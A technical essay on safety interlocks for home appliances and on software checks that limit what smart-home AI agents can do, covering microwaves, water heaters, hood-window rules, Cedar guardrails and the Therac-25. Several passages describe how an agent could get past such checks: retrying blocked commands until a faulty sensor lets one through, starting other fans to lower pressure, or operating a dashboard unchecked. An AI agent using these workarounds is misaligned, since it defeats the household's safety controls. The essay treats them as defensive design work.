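4. If the interlocks have failed to cut the supply, the monitor switch creates a short circuit, a very large current flows, and the fuse blows.

Replacing the fuse alone does not solve the problem, because the new one blows the next time the door opens. The owner cannot use the oven but learns that something is wrong. However, the rule lets a manufacturer monitor only one of the two interlocks, so a fault in the other can still go unnoticed.

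The FDA, the US agency that oversees the rule, advised manufacturers to put one interlock in each of the two supply wires and to connect the monitor last, directly before the transformer. It also recommended checking for wires that, if accidentally swapped, would let current bypass every interlock. In its inspection programme, the FDA classes an oven as a major violation if it lacks either two independent interlocks or a monitor.

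### Microwaves reported to start by themselves

In June 2026, Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission in a letter to investigate Toshiba-branded microwaves made by Midea. It had found 28 reports in the commission's public database, from January 2023 to April 2026, of appliances switching themselves on. Of these, 24 named the same combination microwave and air fryer. One said the appliance had started a fire, and eight said it had also added cooking time while running. The reports are owners' accounts, and the letter gives no test results for the appliances. A failure rate can't be calculated from the reports without sales figures.

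The claim about door switches comes from an Amazon reviewer quoted in *Consumer Reports Warns*, an article on the home-improvement site Hunker. The letter does not mention the switches. The reviewer wrote that a Toshiba microwave started running with the door open, with the turntable and light coming on as soon as the door opened, and blamed the interlock switches. A lamp and turntable can run on a separate circuit from the microwave source, so this does not establish that the oven produced microwaves with its door open, but it is reason enough to stop using the oven. A Sanyo service manual on ManualsOnline instructs repairers to report any microwave that operates with its door open and tell the owner not to use it.

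According to Hunker, Midea told Consumer Reports that it knew of the incidents and that the appliances were safe. It had not commented on any of the 28 reports in the database. Several owners said they had contacted the company and were unhappy with its response, and one wrote that Toshiba had acknowledged a common problem with a sticky button.

6abc's *Consumer Alert* (2013), a report by a Philadelphia television station, covers an older case involving a different manufacturer. The same commission had received more than 40 reports of KitchenAid microwaves turning on by themselves. Whirlpool, which owns the brand, first said it could not verify any of the reports and later acknowledged malfunctions.

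A microwave's door interlock blocks only the combination "microwaves on and door open". It doesn't prevent an empty oven from starting by itself at night with the door shut, so all the door switches in the 28 reported appliances could have been working properly. It also doesn't prevent an AI system from remotely starting a microwave with a plastic box inside. To prevent that, the oven would need another permissive, such as someone having opened and shut the door within the last few minutes. Consumer Reports advises owners to unplug the oven after use until Midea or the commission finds the cause.

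### A second switch on the water heater

An immersion heater is an electric element inside a cylinder of water, with a thermostat that switches it off at the chosen temperature. If the thermostat's contact sticks closed, the element keeps heating until the water boils. In many older British houses, a pipe leads from the top of the cylinder to a cold-water tank in the roof, and boiling water can rise through it into the tank.

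Rhianna Hardie, a ten-month-old girl in Somerset, was killed in November 2006 when the water tank above her bedroom overheated and gave way while she slept. The Independent reported from the inquest that her mother had noticed hot water coming out of the cold taps that evening. The coroner blamed the failed thermostat and said that up to 3.5 million homes could be at risk of a similar fault. In its May 2008 safety alert, *Scalding risk from domestic hot water systems*, HSE described such accidents as likely to be extremely rare and counted two deadly incidents in the previous four years. The Chester Chronicle reported that the coroner knew of one earlier death, in Cornwall in 2002, which is too early to be one of HSE's two.

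A thermal cut-out with its own temperature sensor and its own contact protects against this fault. The current has to pass through both the thermostat's contact and the cut-out's, which opens at a higher temperature. In normal use the thermostat always switches off first, so the cut-out's contact hardly ever moves and does not wear out from constant switching. If the thermostat sticks, the water gets hotter than usual, the cut-out opens, and the heating stops, whether the command for more heat came from a dial, an energy manager or a language model.

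HSE notes that guidance had recommended fitting a cut-out whenever someone repaired, replaced or installed an immersion heater since April 2004, more than two years before Rhianna Hardie's death. An old heater that nobody touched could keep its old thermostat. Her death in 2006 led to a campaign to reach the homes that still had one. The Electrical Safety Council (2008), a British consumer safety body, told homeowners the day after the inquest that a simple upgrade or a new thermostat would prevent the fault.

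A cut-out would have kept the water from getting close to boiling, but overheating was only one cause of the accidents. HSE attributed them mainly to plastic tanks that did not have a board under their whole base. A properly supported tank might have held even when the water was that hot.

Even several safety switches don't make an appliance completely safe. WorkSafe New Zealand requires kettles to have two safety switches in addition to the thermostat. Its investigators still concluded that a faulty kettle most likely caused a house fire that killed three people in 2015. They could not reproduce such a fire and knew of no others among more than 66,000 kettles of that model.

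### Resetting by hand

After an interlock trips, it can let the device restart once conditions return to normal, or it can keep the device off until someone resets it. Engineers call the second option latching. HSE describes two kinds of cut-out for water heaters, one that someone has to reset by hand and one that works only once and then needs replacing. If the cut-out reset itself, the heater would come back on when the water cooled, and the faulty thermostat would let it overheat again. The cut-out would then be controlling the temperature in place of the thermostat until it wore out too.

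A latch is less important for the hood, because its interlock usually trips only when somebody has shut the window. Running the hood is safe again as soon as the window is open, and the devices approved by DIBt restore the power then. If the hood's switch was left on, the fan may start unexpectedly, but there is no hidden fault to make that dangerous.

A relay can provide a latch without any software. The current to its coil passes through a start button, and one of the relay's own contacts forms a second path around the button. Pressing the button switches the relay on, which closes the contact and keeps the relay on after the button is released. If the current stops even briefly, the relay switches off and the contact opens. The relay then stays off until somebody presses the button again, even if power has returned.

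This circuit can also enforce the sauna rule. The button beside the sauna is the start button, and a switch that opens with the door is wired into the coil's supply. Opening the door or cutting the power makes the relay drop out and blocks a remote start.

Any reset button should be on the device, where the person pressing it can see what is wrong. Like the sauna's, it should be out of reach of apps and AI systems. A manual reset doesn't guarantee that anyone finds the fault, since a resident can keep pressing the button. A single-use cut-out makes it harder to keep restarting the device because each restart requires a new part.

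### Residents who bypass the interlock

The plug-in version of the German hood switch has a socket for the hood's plug. If the switch blocks residents too often, they can most easily bypass it by plugging the hood into an ordinary socket. A bracket over the plug prevents this. Three ordinary screws and a one-way screw, which a screwdriver can tighten but not loosen, hold the bracket in place. DIBt also requires the manual to warn users that removing the bracket is deliberate and grossly negligent.

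With these devices, a spare magnet on the window would only keep the hood off. To cheat, a resident would have to unscrew the existing magnet, which takes a screwdriver and a few minutes. The screws therefore deter impulsive tampering more than determined tampering.

Some design details make an interlock less annoying. EVC Bonn's *Frequenz*, a seller's page for a radio-linked hood switch, says that with suitable wiring the hood's lamp works even while the window is shut. An indicator light that shows why the hood is blocked also helps. On the device in the 2018 approval, a steady red light means that the window is not open far enough, and a flashing one means a fault. On the newer device, the light goes out in both cases, so someone who has opened the window and still can't run the hood may conclude that the interlock is useless when the cause is a broken cable.

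### Which rules a circuit can express

Contacts wired in series act as an "and", because current flows only when all of them are closed, while contacts wired in parallel act as an "or", because one closed contact is enough. The exact hood rule uses two contacts in parallel, one closed only while the stove is cold and the other closed only while the window is open, so either can power the relay. This takes one more sensor and two more wires than the simpler rule.

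Rules that limit how many devices run at once are harder to build in hardware. If at most two of three garden sprinklers may run at once, the circuit has to check a single group of three. With ten sprinklers and the same limit, there are 120 possible groups of three, and a circuit that checked each group separately would need 360 contacts. An engineer could design a circuit with fewer contacts, but it would be hard for others to read. Unlike IoTSafe, a simple contact also can't forecast overheating and can only act at a fixed limit.

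Changing a hardware interlock is expensive because someone has to alter the wiring. If a family buys a vented tumble dryer, the hood's interlock doesn't control it until an electrician connects the two, and the control box in the 2024 approval can switch at most 1,400 watts. The built-in device in the 2018 approval requires a specialist firm, which must also record the first test in operation. Radio can replace the cable to the window, and DIBt's *Allgemeine bauaufsichtliche Zulassung/Allgemeine Bauartgenehmigung Nr. Z-85.2-5* (2025) approves a series of switches that use it. A radio link avoids drilling through walls, but it introduces new faults, such as interference, and often needs replacement batteries.

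## Interlocks built in software

A software interlock can cover a new tumble dryer without new wiring, as soon as someone adds the dryer to a rule. It can also count how many sprinklers are running and keep a record of what it blocked. But it depends on messages that may arrive late or not at all, and it can stop only the commands that pass through it.

### Checking one command

The same steps work for any rule about device states:

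1. The program receives the command before the device does and holds it back.
2. It looks up the latest state of every device in the rules that concern this command, and the time of each measurement.
3. It replaces any missing or outdated state with the more dangerous value.
4. It works out the state combination that would exist after the command.
5. It compares this combination with the forbidden ones.
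6. If none matches, it passes the command on and waits for the device to confirm its new state. Otherwise it rejects the command.
7. It records the command, the sender, the states with their ages, and the result.

Suppose the stove is burning, the window is shut and the hood is off when an assistant sends "hood on". The current combination is harmless, so a program that checked only the current state would allow the command. Step 4 changes H to true, which gives the forbidden combination H and F and not W, so the program rejects the command.

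Step 2 checks only the rules that concern the command, because the house may already be in a forbidden combination. A program that checked every rule would then reject even "bedroom light on", since the forbidden combination would still exist afterwards. The paper *MAVERICK* (Mazhar, Li and colleagues, 2023) criticises several earlier systems for assuming that a house never gets into such a state. Once it does, those systems can block or allow the wrong commands. A command that puts a device into its safe state, such as "hood off", should always pass.

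The record helps a resident tell a justified block from one caused by a broken sensor. If the window contact has reported "shut" for three weeks in July, the contact is probably faulty. The record should also include commands that the interlock allowed, because after an accident they show which readings it relied on.

### Missing and old readings

A hub often stores the last message from each device and shows it as the current state. If the window contact's battery dies while the window is open, the hub may go on showing "open" for weeks, and an interlock relying on that reading would let the hood run even after someone shut the window. The interlock therefore has to treat the fire as burning if its state is unknown, and the window as shut if its state is unknown. Loss of current has the same effect in a wired interlock.

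The age limit for window readings depends on how often the sensor reports. With a limit of one minute, a cheap sensor that reports only a few times an hour would block the hood almost all the time. With a limit of one hour, the hood could run with the window shut for most of an hour if the message about the closing got lost. An interlock's window contact therefore has to repeat its state often, even when nothing changes. If it reports every 20 seconds and the limit is 60 seconds, the hood keeps running after one lost message but stops within a minute if the battery dies. Frequent messages drain the battery faster, which is one reason to run a cable to the window.

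Messages can also arrive in the wrong order when a home has several platforms or communication paths, and two platforms can record different states for the same device. In a survey of 85 homes, *Delay Wreaks Havoc on Your Smart Home* (Chi, Fu and colleagues, 2022) found that 62% used more than one platform and another 20% had one platform but several communication paths. Ordinary delays are usually below a second, so Chi and colleagues consider both problems minor unless somebody delays messages on purpose.

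An interlock can use two simple checks to guard against messages that arrive out of order or late. The window contact numbers its messages, and the interlock discards any message with a lower number than the last one it accepted. An old "open" that arrives after a newer "shut" then has no effect. The interlock should also count a reading's age from when it was measured. If it counted from arrival, a message delayed by ten minutes would look new.

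### Every route has to pass through the check

*IOTGUARD* (Celik, Tan and McDaniel, 2019) describes a program that builds the check into the apps that control the home. The program, IoTGuard, reads the source code of a SmartThings app and inserts a request before each device command. When the app runs, the request sends the triggering event and the intended action to a server in the house. The server adds them to a graph of which apps trigger which others, and looks for a path that breaks a rule. It replies "pass" or "reject", and the app carries out the command only if it passes.

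The researchers wrote 20 apps with deliberate flaws, and IoTGuard caught all 12 rule violations in them. They also ran 65 published apps in a simulated home with 29 devices, where IoTGuard blocked 16 unwanted states. Its checks added about 17% to an app's running time.

Thirty of the 65 apps used to test IoTGuard came from IFTTT, a service that links devices to online accounts. IFTTT runs its rules on its own servers, where the researchers could not add the permission request, so they rebuilt each rule as a SmartThings app. The original rules would have sent their commands without asking permission. Mazhar and colleagues object to this limitation in IoTGuard and other systems that modify apps, including IoTSafe.

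MAVERICK runs the check on a small computer in the house, between the platforms and the devices. The platforms send their commands to that computer, the devices connect to it, and no app has to change. In a trial with a real lock, outlet and bulb, the researchers kept all three from connecting directly to the SmartThings hub. However, MAVERICK doesn't support devices that reach an automation service over an encrypted internet connection, as many Wi-Fi products do. If the hood is one of them, its maker's app can still switch it on.

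A relay in the hood's mains supply solves this problem, as in the wired version, provided that only the interlock can operate it. The interlock then works whether a command comes from the assistant, the maker's app or the buttons on the hood.

### Two commands at once

Even when the interlock checks every command, it can miss a dangerous combination created by two commands at once. For example, while the stove is burning with the window open and the hood off, one routine may switch on the hood as another closes the motorized window.

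| Time | "Hood on" | "Close window" | State of the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | check finds the window open: allowed | | hood off, window open |
| 0.1 s | | check finds the hood off: allowed | hood off, window open |
| 0.3 s | fan starts | motor starts | hood on, window closing |
| 20 s | | window is shut | **forbidden combination** |

Both checks were correct when they ran. The error arises because each command then changed a state that the other command's check had already read.

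A lock prevents this. Before the program checks a command, it reserves every device in the rule for that command, and it releases them only when the commanded device has confirmed its new state. If "hood on" gets the lock first, "close window" has to wait until the hood is confirmed running, and the program then rejects it. In the opposite order, the window closes and the program rejects "hood on". The household may prefer one result, but neither is dangerous. The lock has to cover every device in the rule because if "hood on" locked only the hood and "close window" only the window, both would go ahead as before.

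A single queue, in which the program finishes each command before it checks the next, has the same effect and is easier to get right. Only commands for devices that appear in a rule need to go through the queue, so the lights respond as quickly as before.

Both methods let a slow command hold up the others, so a user may wait 20 seconds for a window to move before learning whether the hood will start. The program can instead treat the window as shut as soon as it passes the command to close it, and as open only once the contact reports it open. It can then reject "hood on" immediately. Likewise, it treats the hood as running as soon as it passes the command to start it. If a confirmation never arrives, the program treats the device's state as unknown.

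In *Home, SafeHome*, Ahsan, Yang and colleagues measured how often two conflicting routines leave some lights on and others off. They connected seven smart plugs and started a routine that switched all the lights on one after another, then shortly afterwards started a second that switched them all off. The lights should have ended up all on or all off. The share of runs that ended in a mixture grew quickly with the number of plugs, and it was higher when the second routine started sooner.

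Their system, SafeHome, borrows serial equivalence, a standard from databases. Even when commands from different routines overlap, the house must end up in a state it could have reached by running the routines one after another. A fuller paper from the same group, *Home, SafeHome* (2020), reports that a version with this guarantee was at most 23% slower than ordinary home automation.

Serial equivalence alone would not prevent the forbidden combination of a running hood and a closed window, because running "hood on" and then "close window" in strict order also produces it unless something checks the rule between the two commands. Ahsan and colleagues therefore combine serial equivalence with safety rules. SafeHome can check all of a routine's commands when the routine starts, which avoids starting a routine it can't finish. It must check each command again right before sending it, because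 the house may have changed in the meantime.

One of their rules requires the exhaust fan to run whenever the stove is on, because cooking fumes can kill pet birds. In a kitchen with both a cooker and a wood stove, this rule can conflict with the hood rule, which prohibits running the fan while the wood stove is burning and the window is shut. Under those conditions, no fan setting would satisfy both rules if the cooker were on, so the interlock has to keep the cooker off until someone opens the window. The rules also need separate names for the two stoves, or the program will require the fan whenever someone lights a fire.

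### Changes that no command announces

A program that checks only commands will not respond when someone lights a stove with a match, pushes a window shut or turns a valve by hand, because these actions send no command.

MAVERICK therefore keeps its own copy of all device states and updates it from the devices' reports. It checks the rules when a command arrives, when a device reports a change, and when a timer runs out. Each rule has a list of corrective actions. For the rule "if the sprinkler is on, the water valve is open", MAVERICK drops any command to close the valve and sends a command to open the valve if it is already shut. In one test, the researchers closed the valve and then simulated smoke, which turned on the sprinkler. MAVERICK then opened the valve. For the hood, the corrective action would be "hood off", which would make the rule a trip in software.

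Such a trip always comes a little late, because the sensor has to report and the command has to reach the device. SafeHome gives each rule a tolerance window within which the house must return to a permitted combination, for example five seconds for an exhaust fan. A few seconds of fumes from a wood stove are probably tolerable. No delay is acceptable for the generator, because the street line becomes live the instant both breakers close, so a later correction can't replace the plate between the handles.

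Mazhar and colleagues tested MAVERICK in a virtual home modelled on one with 70 devices. They replayed 500 events from simulated normal operation and 500 from a simulated malfunctioning home. MAVERICK took 10 corrective actions in the first set and 70 in the second, and the researchers judged all of them correct. The paper's text gives the rate as 10–14% of events, but these counts work out to 2% and 14%. With 1,000 rules, each message took 5 milliseconds longer. The number of messages MAVERICK could handle per second fell to a fifth with 100 rules and to a 42nd with 1,000, but the slowdown would be barely noticeable in a home with only a few interlock rules.

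The tests assume that every device reports its state correctly and carries out every command, but a hood whose relay has welded shut keeps running after it is switched off. After sending "hood off", the interlock has to confirm that the fan has stopped, preferably by measuring its current, and sound an alarm if it hasn't.

While running, MAVERICK doesn't check corrective actions against the rules before sending them, so the actions need to be written as carefully as the rules. For example, the paper's list of rules gives "unlock" as the correction for a front door left unlocked while everybody is away. This is presumably a mistake, since the text describes MAVERICK locking the door, but a program would carry out the action as listed. Mazhar and colleagues provide a separate tool that searches for such errors before the rules go into use. They also prove that no tool can determine, for every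 possible system, whether a way back to safety exists. Theirs works because it assumes a finite number of devices and values and only one broken rule at a time.

Corrections that stop a device are also easier to justify than corrections that start one. In the paper's example, the resident has shut the water valve for maintenance and forgotten to reopen it. If a plumber still has the pipe open, reopening the valve floods the house. Flooding may be acceptable during a fire, but somebody should decide that in advance.

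### Checks on an agent's tool calls

An AI agent is a language model that can act through software tools. It sends its commands as tool calls, which ordinary code can check in the same way. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) call such checks symbolic guardrails in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. They examined 126 rules for an airline customer service agent, an in-car voice assistant and a medical records assistant. Code could enforce 93 of them, and 88 of those needed only simple checks, such as comparing two values before a call. The 33 that it could not enforce concerned matters like tone, invented facts and common sense. A language model generated most of the medical rules, because the original test collection had none.

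The researchers then ran agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, with the full rules in the agents' instructions in every run. Without the checks in code, agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of tasks. The rate was highest in tasks where a simulated user tried to provoke a violation. With the checks, agents broke none of these rules, because the code rejects every call that would break one.

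More surprisingly, the agents completed at least as many tasks with the checks as without them. The in-car assistant, which operates devices such as fog lights and is the closest of the three to a home, completed 72% of its tasks at the first attempt with the checks and 59% without. In the airline tasks, adding the checks raised GPT-5's rate from 68% to 70%, a difference that could easily be chance. Newer models probably break fewer rules, as GPT-5 broke them in 20% of airline tasks and GPT-4o in 52%. The checks intervene less often when a model breaks fewer rules, but this improvement doesn't provide the certainty that an interlock needs.

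### Current practice in Home Assistant

*Childproofing the Control Plane* (2026), a blog post, shows how to restrict an agent in Home Assistant with Cedar, an open-source language for access rules. When the agent proposes a call, such as unlocking the front door, Cedar checks it against written rules before it runs. The rules can refer to the agent, the action, the device and circumstances such as the time of day. The example rules forbid the agent to unlock doors or disable automations. They allow it to adjust lights and heating, but to warm the bedroom only between certain hours while someone is home. The design is a concept, and its author had not yet connected the three programs.

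The hood rule is easy to add as a permission:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"assistant",
  action == Action::"fan.turn_on",
  resource == Entity::"fan.hood"
)
when { context.fire_out || context.window_open };
```

The two vertical bars mean "or". The rule needs to be a permission rather than a prohibition because Cedar skips any rule it can't evaluate, for example when a reading is missing, and refuses every request that no rule permits. If the stove sensor gives no reading, Cedar skips the permission and the hood stays off. Cedar would also skip a prohibition such as "forbid if the fire burns and the window is shut", and a general permission for fans would then let the hood start. No other permission may include the hood, because it could let the hood start when Cedar skips this one.

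Refusing by default also protects against mistakes in the rules. The blog post gives Home Assistant's command for opening a garage door as "cover.open_cover", but its sample prohibition uses "garage.open_door", so the prohibition would never match the real command. The garage stays shut only because nothing in the examples permits the agent to open it.

*Mesa-core*, a developer's announcement on the Home Assistant forum, describes a ready-made library for the same purpose. It gives each device one of four modes: the agent may act freely, must ask first, may only read the state, or may do nothing. By default, the agent may control lights freely, locks and alarm panels are off limits, and the agent must ask the user about everything else, which would include a hood. The library applies the strictest rule when several apply, and it blocks any request that it can't verify.

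According to the announcement, the first program to use mesa-core blocked every action on off-limits devices in a test, while programs without it blocked 10% to 16%. The developer published this result, and there seems to be no independent test. The result also concerns single devices that an agent may never touch, which is a simpler problem than blocking a forbidden combination of device states.

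Both tools check only what the agent asks for through one program. A resident's app, a routine or a second assistant can start the hood without being checked. The tools also have no trip, because they act only when a request arrives. They are useful as a check before an interlock but can't replace it.

ESPHome, open-source software for small home-made controllers, puts the check closer to the device. Its "interlock" option groups relays on the same controller. Before switching one on, the program switches off the others, and the user can set a pause in between. This suits a window motor, whose opening and closing circuits must never both have current. The option carries out the newest command and cancels the older one, whereas the hood rule requires the program to block a command. For the hood, a user would have to add a condition to the step that switches its relay on, and a second condition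 to switch the relay off when the window shuts.

A controller that directly operates the relay intercepts commands from every app and agent, but its software can't open a welded contact, and its outputs may change briefly during a restart, before the program is running. If even a moment in the wrong combination can do damage, as with the generator's breakers, the relays also need a hardware interlock.

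### Replies to the AI system, and a limit on retries

Hong and colleagues suggest that their agents did better with the checks because each rejection message explained why the call had failed and which rule it had broken. The agent could then try a safer alternative instead of finishing with a wrong result. An agent that receives only "error" doesn't know what to change and may just repeat the call.

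When the interlock refuses to turn on the hood, its reply to the agent should include the rule, the readings and the permitted remedy, for example, "The hood stays off because the stove is burning and the window is shut. Ask a resident to open the window." The reply should distinguish "the window is shut" from "the window contact has not reported for five minutes", since the second problem calls for a new battery. If the agent may open the window itself, the reply can mention that too. It should not offer a way to override the rule. The agent can then pass the explanation on to the person who wanted to clear the cooking smell.

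Explanations can also lead an agent to look for a workaround. An agent told that the hood is blocked might instead start the bathroom fan or the tumble dryer, which also lower the pressure. This does no harm if H covers those fans too, but if H covers only the hood, the agent can lower the pressure despite the rule.

An agent that repeats a blocked command can get past the interlock if a sensor is unreliable. If a loose contact wrongly reports the window open in one reading out of a hundred, at random, a single "hood on" command has a 1% chance of getting through. The probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 3% for three attempts and 63% for a hundred. A program can make a hundred attempts in a few minutes.

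Hong and colleagues give no limit on retries, so a designer has to choose one. A reasonable scheme allows three rejected attempts for the same device. After that, the interlock refuses further requests from the AI system until the readings have permitted the action continuously for, say, ten seconds. This waiting period matters more than the exact number of attempts, because it filters out brief reading errors that could let a retry succeed. The interlock has to keep the count across the whole AI system, because a count kept per conversation would restart from zero in the next one. Commands to switch the hood off should never count towards the limit.

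Mesa-core offers another way to reduce retries by letting an agent look up the rules for a device before acting. The check still has to run on each call, because the window may have closed since the agent looked.

### The argument for learned guards

A fixed rule can use only the facts it is given. *HomeGuard* (Lu, Zhou et al., 2026) argues that this makes rules unsuitable for household robots. For example, the instruction "Heat the food in the microwave" is harmless if the food is in a ceramic bowl but dangerous if the bowl is metal. A room full of objects has too many possible combinations for anyone to write a rule for each, and a program that lists the objects in the scene may leave out a fork on the plate.

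HomeGuard is a model that uses camera images to judge whether a task is safe. Before deciding, it marks the objects the task involves, then nearby objects that could cause harm. The researchers trained it on about 10,000 dangerous and 5,700 safe scenes, which they made by editing photographs of real rooms. After training, the two model sizes tested identified risks more often, by 31 and 42 percentage points, and raised fewer false alarms.

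In Zhang and colleagues' filmed scenes, the conventional detectors triggered too readily and the models not readily enough. Choosing the better of the detectors and the picture-based model for each scene would have given the right answer in 16 of the 17 scenes, but nobody has built a program that makes this choice. Zhang and colleagues conclude that rules are useful partial safeguards but can't anticipate every situation in a home.

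A false match in their wake-word detectors starts an action, whereas a false match in an interlock only prevents one, such as turning on the hood. The result is therefore a good argument against letting a keyword trigger a device, but it has little bearing on a rule that compares a stove sensor with a window contact.

Lu and colleagues' objection is sound for hazards that depend on which objects are in the room. No device in an ordinary kitchen reports whether a bowl is metal, and a camera with a trained model may be the only practical way to find out. But the hood rule has only three values and eight combinations, however cluttered the kitchen is. A camera would also be a poor substitute for the rule's sensors, because it can't detect room pressure or carbon monoxide, and embers under ash may look like a dead fire.

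Fixed rules go wrong when they encode a preference that depends on circumstances. For example, one of IoTGuard's rules requires the light to be off when the user is not home, but some people install apps that turn lights on to make an empty house look occupied. This is a reason to keep the list of interlock rules short and limit it to physical dangers.

The two methods can also work together, if the learned guard may only add restrictions. A command to start the hood must then pass both the fixed rule and the model. If the model misses a danger, the fixed rule still applies. If the model is too cautious, as the models were in Zhang and colleagues' scenes, it refuses some commands needlessly. Commands that make the house safer, such as "hood off" or "open the window", should therefore not need the model's approval.

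## Keeping the interlock independent of the AI system

An AI system will refuse some dangerous commands by itself, and the interlock is meant to block the ones it accepts. This works well only if the two fail at different times. An interlock is independent of an AI system when no single fault, wrong input or intrusion can disable both the interlock and the AI system's ability to refuse dangerous commands.

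If a window contact reports "open" although the window is shut, and both the assistant and the interlock rely on it, neither can detect the danger when someone asks for the hood while the stove is burning. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables two supposedly separate protections.

A part shared by the assistant and the interlock is a concern if its failure leaves the hood running with nothing to stop it. The two usually share the mains supply, but this isn't dangerous in the same way, because a power cut that stops them also stops the hood.

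### What a shared fault costs

A demand is a situation in which the interlock must act to prevent harm, such as a request to turn on the hood while the stove is burning and the window is shut. If the assistant wrongly accepts one such request in 100, the interlock fails to block one in 100, and the two failures are independent, both happen with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 demands.

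If a tenth of each protection's failures come from causes that disable both, the probability of a shared failure is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per demand. The other failures coincide by chance with a probability of 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total is 0.001081, or about once in 900 demands. In a home with 25 demands a year, the average time between joint failures falls from 400 years to 37.

A better interlock hardly changes the joint failure rate. If its separate failures become ten times rarer, the rate only improves to about once in 990 demands, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from shared causes. Reducing shared causes from a tenth of the failures to a hundredth brings the rate to about once in 5,000 demands.

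The shared fraction is the hardest of these figures to estimate because it depends on each home's wiring and configuration. The assistant's error rate also varies with the request. If the assistant has no sensor data showing that the stove is lit, it may accept nearly every request for the hood, leaving the household with only the interlock's protection, which has a failure rate of one in 100.

### Sensors and other inputs

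The interlock should have its own window contact and stove sensor, separate from any the assistant uses. If the household will pay for only one contact, the installer should wire it to the interlock and let the assistant read the contact's state from the interlock. A fallen magnet would give both a false reading, but an error on the hub could not change what the interlock receives.

An interlock should not depend on any value that the AI system can write, such as whether the home is set to Away. Google's Nest thermostats can shut down oil or gas heating in a carbon monoxide emergency. According to Google's *Learn about Emergency Shutoff*, this function is disabled while the home is set to Away, whether a person or the system chose that setting. This is sensible because a false alarm could leave the house dangerously cold if nobody is there to silence it. But if an AI system wrongly concludes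 that everybody has left and sets the home to Away, it also disables the shutoff for anyone still inside.

*Towards Practical Integrity in the Smart Home with HomeEndorser* (Kafle, Jagtap and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to protect such values when a home can't do without them. When an app tries to change a value, HomeEndorser, an addition to Home Assistant, holds the request and checks for physical evidence to support it. For a change from "away" to "home", for example, the front-door lock should have opened and an indoor motion sensor should have detected someone. HomeEndorser uses only recent readings that no app, or only a restricted group of apps, can write. If the evidence is missing, the hub rejects the change.

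The peer-reviewed version, *Practical Integrity Validation in the Smart Home with HomeEndorser* (Kafle, Jagtap and colleagues, 2024), reports that the checks added less than 10% to the running time and caused no false alarms in realistic use. However, HomeEndorser assumes that nobody has tampered with the hub or the devices. It also doesn't check changes made on the hub's dashboard, so an AI agent that can operate the dashboard as a person does would bypass it.

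The same idea can make the hood's inputs more reliable. The interlock would treat the window as open only while two sensors both report it open. The second sensor should work on a different principle, because two magnetic contacts on the same frame would both fail to detect a closed blind outside. A gauge that compares indoor and outdoor pressure would detect the blind once the fan is running, and could stop the hood when the pressure drop exceeds DIBt's limit of 4 pascals. Requiring both sensors would also block the hood needlessly more often. If each sensor is out of order 1% of the time, the hood is unavailable for about 2% of the time that the window is open.

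### One program for control and protection

A hobbyist might run the assistant, the hub and the interlock on one small computer. If the assistant uses up the memory and the computer freezes while the hood is on, nothing turns the hood off when somebody shuts the window. The interlock needs its own controller and a way to detect when that controller freezes. One solution is a circuit that keeps the hood's relay on only while the controller sends it a pulse every second. The circuit has to respond to pulses and ignore a steady voltage, since a frozen program can leave its output stuck at "on". Some appliance standards also require protective software to be separate from other software.

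*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a far more serious case. The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that treated tumours with electrons or X-rays. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits to monitor the beam. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), decided not to duplicate all of these in the new machine and relied more on software. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, some of them fatal.

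In the accidents at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, the machine entered a forbidden combination of states. The operator entered a treatment mode and then corrected it within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. One part of the program moved the turntable in the beam's path to the position for the corrected mode, but another part kept the beam settings for the original mode. The turntable position and the beam settings would each have been correct if the other had matched, but the software apparently had no check that compared them.

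The machine's radiation detectors did not reveal the overdose either, because the beam saturated them and they indicated a low dose. The clinic's physicist had the same problem when he reproduced the fault. He first measured about 804 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation, and found that the dose was above 4,000 only after he adjusted his equipment. An interlock's sensors have to work in the worst conditions they are supposed to detect.

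The Therac-20 had the same bug. When a new class of students started using the machine at the University of Chicago, its fuses and breakers sometimes tripped three times a week, then not at all for months. Frank Borger, the physicist there, traced the shutdowns to the students' unusual ways of editing the settings. Each time, the independent circuits had kept the beam from turning on, and the bug injured no one.

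This is unusually good evidence for separate protection, because the same bug was a nuisance in one machine and deadly in the other. The comparison isn't controlled, though, since the machines differed in other ways, and Leveson and Turner also blame poor software engineering and AECL's readiness to believe it had found the cause. The bug was an ordinary programming error, so the weakness isn't specific to machine learning. Any home that runs its only hood check inside the assistant has the same weakness.

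AECL's final corrections included a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single excessive pulse, without involving the software. The circuit still took its signal from the ion chambers, the machine's radiation detectors. The FDA also insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable to guard against the dangerous combination itself.

In 1983, AECL calculated a probability of one in 100 billion that the computer would select the wrong energy, but it left out programming errors. After an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a small switch, changed it, and claimed that safety had improved by a factor of 100,000. Leveson and Turner suspect that somebody had multiplied the switch's failure probability by those of the other interlocks. That calculation is valid only if the failures are independent, and it doesn't account for software errors.

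Adding a relay doesn't make the interlock independent if the hub can switch the relay on at any time, because the AI system can then operate it like any other device. Leveson notes in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years later, that software often controls the hardware backups that are still in use.

### Power and updates

Whether a shared power supply is harmless depends on the relay. If one plug-in adapter powers both the hub and the interlock's controller, it could burn out while the hood still has mains power. A spring-operated relay would still stop the hood, but a relay that keeps its last position would need a separate supply and a way to switch the hood off when that supply fails.

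A protective function that shares a battery with the controller it backs up can fail along with it, as the Nest fault of January 2016 shows. The Nest Learning Thermostat adjusts the heating to suit a household's habits. In *Nest Thermostat Glitch Leaves Users in the Cold*, a New York Times article reprinted by NDTV, an owner describes setting his to 70°F (21°C) overnight and being woken at 4 a.m. by a crying baby. The thermostat was off, and the baby's room was at 64°F (18°C). Matt Rogers, Nest's co-founder, said that a software update in December had introduced a bug that did not show up for about two weeks.

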